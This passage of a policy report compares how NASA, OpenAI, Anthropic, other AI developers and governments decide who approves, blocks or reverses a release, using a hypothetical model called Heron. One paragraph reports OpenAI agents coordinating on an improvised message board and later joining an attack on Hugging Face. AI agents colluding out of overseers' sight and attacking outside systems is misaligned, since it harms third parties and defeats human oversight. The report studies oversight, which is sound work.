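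Independence also depends on who holds the jobs. In 2018 a NASA council reviewed the separate funding and kept it, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). But SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the agency's associate administrator, its most senior civil servant, also became its chief engineer. Engineering authority had previously passed from the associate administrator to the chief engineer, so a dissenter now has one fewer person to appeal to. The reorganisation also made the heads of NASA's main programme offices report directly to the administrator, which gives the new chief engineer some distance from the programmes he checks.

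### STS-121: an override on the record

The shuttle's second flight after Columbia, STS-121, tested the new approach. Engineers worried about foam on the "ice-frost ramps", which cover brackets on the outside of the fuel tank. At a review in June 2006, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, voted to delay the flight until NASA had redesigned the ramps. Both declined to concur when they signed the certificate of flight readiness. Spaceflight Now reported that this would be the first shuttle flight with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

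The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reports that he did not accept that a catastrophe was probable. He also argued that further delay would put NASA under worse pressure later, because it had to finish building the International Space Station before the shuttle retired in 2010.

O'Connor and Scolese accepted his decision. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), they repeated that they would have redesigned the ramps first, but said they believed the crew could return safely. If foam damaged the shuttle, the astronauts could wait on the space station for rescue. Scolese called that option undesirable but viable in *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*.

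A group of propulsion engineers also objected, calling the risk unacceptable and warning that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program", according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). Yet twelve days after the review, 21 managers and engineers voted unanimously to proceed, as *NASA Clears Space Shuttle Discovery for Saturday Launch* reported. The record of that later vote does not show that the chief engineer had wanted a delay.

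Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely, but one safe flight is very weak evidence about who was right. Suppose each flight has a 2% chance of disaster if the engineers are right and a 0.1% chance if Griffin is right. A safe flight is then 98% likely in the first case and 99.9% likely in the second. An outsider who thought the two sides equally likely to be right should, after one safe flight, lower the chance that the engineers were right from 50% to 49.5%.

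All 21 shuttle flights from STS-121 onwards returned safely. Even if the risk had stayed the same throughout, that record would only lower the chance to about 40%. NASA later redesigned the ramps, so the later flights are even weaker evidence. NASA came to accept damaged seals and falling foam by treating each safe flight as proof that the last decision was sound.

STS-121 is better evidence about the procedure. Griffin knew who disagreed with him and why, and he publicly took responsibility for overruling them. The dissenters had also considered what would happen if they were right, and the crew could have waited for rescue on the International Space Station. People harmed by a dangerous AI model would usually have no such refuge.

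### Starliner: a cautious decision from a troubled process

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, five thrusters shut down as it approached the station, and for a time its movement could not be fully controlled. The crew and flight controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, should return in Starliner or wait for a capsule from Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

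The thrusters worked normally in a test that July, but engineers still feared that the thrusters might fail on the way down, according to Live Science's *Bungled Boeing Starliner mission was the highest order of mishap*. In late August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned the following March after 286 days in space.

Starliner's safe landing doesn't prove that the decision was a false hold, just as Discovery's didn't prove Griffin right. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reported a further failure during the descent, when a thruster on the crew module did not fire, leaving that system unable to tolerate another fault.

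NASA's own investigators later criticised the process behind this cautious decision. All summer, staff disagreed about what they were trying to establish. Some were trying to prove that Starliner was safe for the crew, while others thought NASA should plan to use another capsule unless engineers learned how to prevent the failures from recurring. Charles Precourt, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, said the second approach would have been right, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

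NASA published the Starliner investigation in February 2026. SpaceQ reported that overlapping roles among NASA's commercial crew programme, its space station programme and Boeing had left it unclear who had authority to decide. Staff also saw leaders at the crew programme and Boeing as dismissive of dissent. In a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman*, NASA's new administrator described "decision fatigue" after more than thirty scheduled launch attempts. He added that witnesses commonly believed the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched" (Isaacman, 2026).

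Some of this evidence consists of staff perceptions gathered after the flight had gone wrong. Isaacman was also criticising decisions made before he took over, although the investigators had finished their report by then. Still, the findings count against the view that a dissent procedure is enough, because NASA had had one for well over a decade. They also support Hamilton's argument that people need to know who is in charge.

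The investigation also exposed a limit to the independence of NASA's safety staff. Paying them from outside a programme protects them from pressure by its managers, but not from pressure to meet a goal that the whole agency shares. NASA acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

### Rules for Heron's dissenters

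Heron's company should decide before testing starts what evidence a release requires, and hold the model if that evidence is missing. Mulloy had a point when he complained about a new rule the night before a launch. If NASA had set a minimum temperature for the seals in advance, Thiokol's engineers would not have had to win an argument that night. But the rule cannot require certainty, because nobody can be certain that a launch is safe. The company could limit a release to conditions its testers have covered. If they tried to jailbreak Heron only in single conversations, for example, a version that remembers earlier conversations would need new tests.

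The chair should then ask each reviewer by name for a yes or no, and treat silence as a no. Reinartz's general question to 34 people made it easy to stay quiet, especially for engineers whose managers had just overruled them. A yes-or-no question also prevents the kind of misunderstanding that arose over Rockwell's advice about the ice. A reviewer who is unsure can say no and name the test that would change her mind.

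Objections should reach the chief executive in the objectors' own words, attached to the recommendation. Before the Challenger launch, the director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center relied on a fax from Thiokol's Joe Kilminster giving the company's final position, and considered the matter settled. A chief executive cannot read every doubt that arises during months of testing. NASA limits the number by sending up only the objections that a dissenter formally asks to pursue, so the manager she disagrees with does not choose among them.

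The company must also decide who pays the people expected to object. Boisjoly worked for a supplier that wanted to keep NASA's business, while O'Connor's and Scolese's salaries did not depend on the shuttle programme. Heron's board could set the safety team's budget and pay, so that the head of product could not cut either after an unwelcome finding.

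## Who can approve, block or reverse a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, one person decides whether to release a model, with help from advisers, while at Anthropic two people must agree. Each company also has a body that is supposed to put safety before profit. OpenAI's is a committee of directors that can stop a particular release, while Anthropic's is an outside trust that influences releases mostly by choosing directors.

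Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers who advises and who decides. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) refers readers to that appendix for the details. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware give a board committee more power than Appendix B mentions.

### The chief executive and his advisers

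Under Appendix B, "OpenAI Leadership" makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept its residual risk. OpenAI defines leadership as the chief executive, currently Sam Altman, or anyone he designates. The appendix doesn't limit whom he can designate, so under these rules Heron's chief executive could leave the decision to the head of product. The US government's authorizing officials cannot delegate the acceptance of risk in this way. Delegation lets decisions proceed when the chief executive is away, which the FDA achieves by publishing a list of officials who may sign.

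OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is the internal committee that advises the chief executive. It makes recommendations on releases, approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This last power could matter a great deal, because the framework can apply to changes in an old model, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights, and a change that falls outside the framework needs no report to the SAG.

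The SAG can only advise on the release itself, and the leadership it advises appoints its members and chair. Members serve for one year, after which leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but it also lets a chief executive who dislikes the group's advice choose different advisers the following year. Under the proposals for AI ethics boards, members would choose their own successors to prevent this.

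Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group therefore lacks the power to delay that Frances Kelsey used against thalidomide. It can ask for another study of Heron, but the chief executive does not have to wait for it.

OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary that leaves out highly sensitive information. It also promises to publish its reasons for each major release, with redactions where necessary. But Appendix B does not require the chief executive to tell the board that he has overridden the SAG, or to tell the public that the SAG objected. It also does not require anyone to record the minority's view when the SAG's chair settles a disagreement. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, but unlike staff at NASA, they have no right to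 take a technical disagreement to the top of the organization.

### Whether the framework binds the chief executive

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) examines what the framework requires, encourages and merely allows. It concludes that the framework allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous capabilities.

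The wording partly supports them. A model that reaches the High threshold "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and the SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do. If the SAG finds Heron's jailbreak defences too weak, then on a strict reading the company cannot release Heron until they improve. On a looser reading, the chief executive can reject that finding, judge the defences sufficient himself, and release Heron without breaking the rule. The looser reading fits Appendix B better, because the appendix gives leadership "all final decisions".

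OpenAI's leadership also decides on changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, after hearing from the SAG. The chief executive can therefore loosen a rule as well as interpret it, unless the board stops him. Janet Woodcock did not have that power when she overruled her reviewers on eteplirsen, because she was applying a legal standard she could not change. A defender of the framework could still reply that any final decision-maker can overrule advisers, and that OpenAI's board, like the FDA's commissioner, could have the last word.

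OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are substantial, but the framework does not require anyone outside management to agree that OpenAI has met them.

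Under the framework's strictest rule, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

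OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, said the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups, objected that OpenAI was improvising protections that its framework should already have contained. The protections may still have been good, but OpenAI was setting its standard while preparing to launch the model, which a written framework is supposed to prevent.

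### Two frameworks, one of them under revision

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, it also described other changes, mostly to how it trains and monitors its models, that don't affect who approves a release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that new monitoring, meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company was also introducing safeguards earlier in development.

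The Next Web also reported that outside organisations would help revise the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so Appendix B remains the best guide to its procedure. The lack of a new version doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it had promised only to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. But parts of the text are out of date. For example, it refers to a single OpenAI board, and there are now two.

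The next version may have to cover more decisions. On 28 September OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and that it was working on a framework for this. The chief executive, the SAG or someone else would then have to read the documents and decide whether training may continue.

It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence for the SAG. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the company did spread those staff across other teams, the SAG might rely more on evidence from people whose managers want to launch.

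The *Frontier Governance Framework* has more legal force than the *Preparedness Framework* because, as Not For Private Gain points out, failing to follow it can bring penalties in California. But the group calls it a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*. For instance, it mentions the SAG's recommendations but does not make the SAG responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are good enough. It also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released to outsiders.

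The newer document is broader in one respect, because it covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for severe harm. OpenAI describes the two as complementary and says the *Preparedness Framework* goes beyond the law in places. A regulator who wanted to enforce the SAG's role would still have to argue that a reference to Appendix B makes the appendix part of the legal commitment.

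The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* also gives a role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the European Union. They oversee systemic risk there. After its legal department has managed the drafting of material changes to the framework, OpenAI presents them to these directors and to a committee of the parent organisation "for oversight". The framework does not say that either body must approve the changes, or that the Irish directors can stop a release.

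### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI agreed to conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

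Under one of several safety conditions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people) benefits all of humanity. On paper, the condition addresses the conflict of interest that worries critics of a single decision-maker. But it is hard to enforce, because a director who wants a launch for commercial reasons can usually give another reason, such as the good the model will do.

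The conditions also strengthened the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Appendix B describes the SSC as a committee of OpenAI's board that can review decisions and demand information, but it is now a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

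The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter said in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the power to request that OpenAI delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

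Kolter was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk had brought against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Many other times, he said, it had delayed a release by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee has real influence, but Not For Private Gain's account of it does not specify which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept. It would be a harder test if the chief executive wanted to launch a model and the committee refused for months.

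### A veto or a reversal?

Appendix B gives the board only the power to reverse decisions. The 2025 agreements go further and give the SSC a contractual "approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which sounds like a veto.

Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that OpenAI's models at least sometimes wait for the committee. If so, the company has something close to two-key approval for those models, in which management and directors must both agree. If the committee has to step in to stop a release, OpenAI has a single decision-maker whom the committee can overrule. The difference matters when the committee is slow, divided or uninformed.

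The committee had four members when O'Brien interviewed Kolter, so it could split two against two over Heron. A tie would block Heron if a release needs majority approval, but would let it go on sale if halting a release needs a majority. Kolter, the only one of the four who does not also sit on the company's board, would need one colleague to join him in stopping Heron under the first rule and two under the second.

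Outsiders cannot tell which rule applies. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish both the contract containing the approval right and the board resolution setting out the committee's authority. OpenAI has also not explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security". Releasing a new frontier model presumably counts, but adding a feature that lets an old model control a customer's computer might not, even though it could create a similar risk.

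It is also unclear which board can reverse a decision, because Appendix B gives that power to "the Board" without specifying the company's or the nonprofit's. The two boards have mostly the same members, since every nonprofit director except Kolter also serves on the company's board. Altman, the chief executive, is on both, so he belongs to whichever board might reverse his decision, although he left the SSC in 2024.

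### What the committee knows

A committee can stop a dangerous release only if it learns of the danger. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants. When a lawyer in the Musk case asked about safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

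Taylor was answering a question about research, so his answer doesn't show that the nonprofit neglects oversight. The committee may get help that OpenAI has not made public. But if the committee relies on the company's staff for information, it may, like Heron's two key-holders, miss anything left out of the file it is given.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a company can miss warning signs from its own models. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, began exchanging messages on an improvised board on 12 May 2026. Some staff noticed but did not understand what it meant. In July hundreds of agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier problems. The committee could hardly have acted on a danger that management had not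 recognised, which is a reason to give it staff who can investigate independently. OpenAI has since said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation.

The agreements give OpenAI until late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to have at least one director besides Kolter who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet named one. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined in July, served on both boards. Each also ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer, and customers may want the newest models quickly even if they may also want them to be safe.

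Not For Private Gain has a position to defend, since it regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. Some of its complaints are about what OpenAI has not published, rather than anything it has done wrong. But it judged OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, because of Kolter's testimony. Nathan Calvin, one of the lawyers behind the report, told O'Brien in 2025 that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper". The two delays make "words on paper" too harsh a description, but the secrecy around them makes it hard to conclude much more.

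### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 from July 2026, requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the company's risk reports and the deployment plans that follow from them.

If the chief executive and the RSO disagree, the model stays unreleased, as Heron did under two-key approval. A chief executive who wanted to release it would have to persuade the RSO, offer narrower terms, or find a different RSO.

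The last possibility is why it matters who appoints the RSO and who can dismiss her. If the chief executive can replace her at will, he can get around her veto by doing so. If the directors have to agree, he would need to explain to them why he wanted to remove someone who had just refused to approve a release. Even without such a rule, dismissing an RSO after a refusal would probably attract a lot of attention.

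In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. As a founder, Kaplan is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, and as chief science officer he can understand a risk report well. But he also has a large personal interest in the company's success, and he helps build the models whose risks he must judge. NASA created its technical authorities to avoid the second problem.

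Founders who have worked together for years may also make the same mistakes, and then a second approval prevents far fewer false releases. The rule would offer more protection if the RSO came from outside the company and could order her own tests.

### When rivals' risks are part of the argument

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) usually hear about a decision only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have made it. They gain a veto when the risk report relies heavily on comparing the model's risk with that of other companies' models.

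The exception covers the argument that rivals would release the dangerous ability anyway. Each of several rivals can say this about the others, so the argument could otherwise justify almost any release. Executives who want to keep up with competitors are badly placed to judge it, so it makes sense to involve people with less at stake.

OpenAI sets conditions on when a rival's behaviour can justify weaker safeguards, but leaves management to decide whether it has met them. Anthropic has a stronger check on who makes that judgment, because it requires extra approvals when the comparison with rivals plays a major role. This works only if someone reliably recognises when it does. A report could mention rivals briefly and base its conclusion on other grounds, even if the executives were mainly thinking about the competition.

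### The trust behind Anthropic's board

The LTBT's main power is to elect directors. In 2023, Anthropic said it planned for the trust to have five trustees. They would hold a special class of shares that let them elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority of the board.

This lets the trustees influence releases, but only slowly. If they thought Heron's chief executive was reckless, they could elect directors who would supervise him more strictly or replace him. They could not use that power to stop a launch planned for the following week. Once elected, directors also owe duties to the company and need not vote as the trustees would like.

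The 2023 terms also limited the trust by letting a large enough supermajority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees' independence depended partly on how votes were divided among the founders, employees and investors, including any extra votes attached to founders' shares. If a change needed 80% of the votes, for example, any group with more than 20% could protect the trust by refusing to agree. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, and a public sale brings in shareholders who may care less about the trust than the early investors did.

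OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop an individual release, but most of its members also help run the company. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in a launch, but they ordinarily hear about it only after the decision. Neither company has given a clear veto over every major release to a body that is fully separate from the business.

The table sets out the powers at each company, with the main points that remain unclear.

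| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | SAG, whose members the chief executive or his delegate appoints | Staff experts who draft the risk report, and colleagues who look for flaws in it |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and RSO together |
| Vetoes | SSC, through its approval right | Chief executive or RSO, by refusing approval; also the board and LTBT if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
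| Reverses | The board | The board, through its general authority over the chief executive |
| Is informed | SSC, which can also demand reports; employees can request a summary | Board and LTBT, after the decision |
| Remains unclear | Which releases need the SSC's approval, what happens if it is divided, which board can reverse a decision, and whether anyone must report an override | What protects an RSO who refuses, and who judges whether a comparison with rivals plays a major role |

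## Other developers, and outsiders who can block a release

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about who approves a release than most of their competitors do. Five other developers have comparable documents: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). Microsoft's document has the same title as one of OpenAI's. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) adds an important detail about Google DeepMind.

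| Developer and version | Who approves a release | Who else can refuse | How precise the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A "Launch Review forum" | Nobody identified | Google names the forum but not its members or voting rule |
| Meta, version 2 | The Chief AI Officer, or in one passage the Director of Alignment and Risk | Possibly a company-wide launch review; the board only oversees | Specific posts, but conflicting rules |
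| Microsoft (February 2026) | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody identified; internal audit and the board oversee | A category of officers, with no number or voting rule |
| Amazon (undated) | "Senior leadership" | Nobody identified | No definition of senior leadership |
| xAI (June 2026) | Not stated | Nobody identified | A test for release, but nobody named to apply it |

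Only Meta specifies which officers approve a model, and its rules conflict. Under the passage on deployment decisions, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk may approve a model, but the passage on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. If either officer's approval is enough, Meta would tend to release more unsafe models than if one officer decided alone. The difference may be small in practice, because the director works for the Chief AI Officer and would hesitate to approve a model their superior had refused.

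The director may have more power at an earlier stage. The two officers together assign each model a risk threshold, which determines the security measures Meta must have before it considers deployment. A director who rejected a lenient threshold could delay a release, though Meta doesn't explain how it would settle the disagreement. Employees who think the officers have broken the rules can report them confidentially, but the report goes to both officers and Meta's internal governance team.

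Google DeepMind appears to decide by committee. Google reported in February that the Launch Review forum "approves model releases", while the framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". These are probably the same body, but outsiders cannot tell whether one member can block a release or whether the chief executive can overrule the rest. That uncertainty mattered more after Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) listed the news in early August. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked Google DeepMind in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, called the framework's governance section "thin" but otherwise welcomed the new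 version.

Google DeepMind also lets its reviewers conclude that a release adds little risk if another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic brings in its board and its trust when such a comparison plays a major role, but Google DeepMind mentions no extra approval.

On paper, Microsoft separates the people who build a model from those who approve its release better than Amazon does. Microsoft's approvers run its AI governance programme, although they may delegate the decision to anyone. They receive a recommendation setting out the case that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and they must check that staff made an honest effort to find out what the model can do. At Amazon, a report that a model has crossed a danger threshold goes to the senior vice-president whose team built it, the chief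 security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and reviews the evidence for a "go/no-go decision". If senior leadership includes that vice-president, someone with a great deal to gain from the launch helps decide whether it goes ahead.

xAI will release a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but does not identify who determines this. It does appoint "risk owners", whose listed duties are to reduce risks and watch for incidents. An engineer at xAI who found a serious flaw could not learn from the framework whom she had to convince.

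When a company's public wording is vague, outsiders can't check whether the right person approved a model or whether anyone objected. Any of the five companies may still have a more detailed private rulebook.

A model can also reach many people before the main release decision. Meta may test a model on a limited percentage of its users after a preliminary assessment, and it is unclear whether this needs the same approval as a full release. Meta's apps have more than three billion users, so a test on 1% of them would reach over 30 million people.

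### What the law requires

None of the three main laws and codes that cover these companies lets an outsider veto a release. The European Union goes furthest in specifying who should do what. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

Under the code's safety chapter, companies should assign four responsibilities. At Heron's company, the head of product might manage the risks her work creates (ownership). A chief risk officer would track those risks (monitoring), a board committee would supervise them both (oversight), and internal auditors would check whether the arrangement works (assurance). The executive who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development. This would give Heron's chief executive at least one senior colleague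 whose main job isn't to launch models.

That colleague does not need a veto. The company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office without waiting for permission. It must state whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead, but it may answer that they do not. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had a power of reversal, in the terms used for Heron. It can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine one that refuses.

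xAI's framework cites the code's safety chapter several times, yet the published text does not allocate the four responsibilities. The company may have told the AI Office more than it told the public. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, though the AI Act still applies to it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow its procedures. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework. Neither state requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

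These state laws can penalise a developer for breaking its own published rules, which gives it a reason to keep the rules vague. If Meta released a model without the Chief AI Officer's approval, a prosecutor could cite the published rule that requires it. xAI has made no comparable commitment. A legislature could remove this incentive by requiring every framework to name the post that must approve a release and anyone who can block it.

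The laws have changed other parts of the frameworks. Microsoft revised its document in February 2026, after the EU code and both state laws. Its change log lists two new risk categories, a new update schedule and a wider range of models, but no change to who approves a release.

### How Washington intervened in 2026

The US government restricted several releases in 2026 without using any of these laws. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their most advanced models early. Officials would have up to 30 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft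 had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

On paper, Trump's AI executive order would let the government see a model early but not stop its release. The National Security Agency would run classified tests, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress, and that the order cited no statute granting it.

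The government did stop one ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, probably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

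The government's stated concern was that someone could jailbreak Fable 5 and use it to find weaknesses in software. The warning seems to have come partly from Amazon. In a Reuters story carried by Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised security concerns with senior officials that week. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models, so it could both lose and gain from action against Anthropic.

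It is unclear which official made the decision or what evidence that person required. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. It also argued that export law was never meant for this purpose.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This time the government acted before the public launch, so its role was closer to a veto, although OpenAI formally agreed to the limits. It is again unclear which office vetted the organisations or what criteria it used. By mid-July the administration was choosing which companies could use new models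 from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had gone through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not plan to publish it. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

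In mid-October, Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing would mean fewer independent testers. Google, for example, gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The events of June make that plausible, because a developer that declines to offer early access now knows that the government can find another legal tool to take its model off the market after launch, when customers already depend on it.

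### Independence from the company is not enough

The best argument for an outside veto is that it supplies what the companies' internal checks lack. A government reviewer has no stake in the launch, does not answer to the chief executive, and may also know things the company does not. Meta accepts that it must work with government officials on certain catastrophic risks because they have knowledge needed for a proper assessment. An elected government also has a better claim than any executive to accept a risk on the public's behalf.

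An outside reviewer can also cover every company at once. In the earlier example of five companies with the same dangerous ability, the chance that at least one released it was 67%. Suppose a government reviewer, who wrongly approves such an ability 20% of the time, makes one independent judgment that binds all five. The chance would fall to 0.2 × 67%, or about 13%, compared with 18% if each company instead added a second approver of its own.

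The drawback is that the government's mistakes also apply to everyone. If its reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, the public loses a safe and useful ability 10% of the time, whereas five companies deciding separately would almost never all hold it back. The government also can't block releases in other countries. If a sixth company abroad has the same dangerous ability and its own single reviewer, the chance of a release rises from 13% to 31%.

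Critics of the American interventions object that officials who are independent of the company may still act for political reasons. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the administration's first priority seemed to be "taking down Anthropic", and worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety or hostility explained the order. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later are some evidence that hostility wasn't the whole explanation. But the suspicion does harm even if it is false, because other developers can't learn what makes a model unsafe from a decision that may have been a punishment.

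Secrecy makes that suspicion hard to test. Keeping some details classified makes sense, because publishing the government's hacking tests could help developers train their models to pass them and show attackers what officials fear. That doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers, who decides, or how a company can appeal. Smaller developers also complain, Nolan reported, that larger rivals that know the rules may get a head start. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create civilian oversight of frontier AI.

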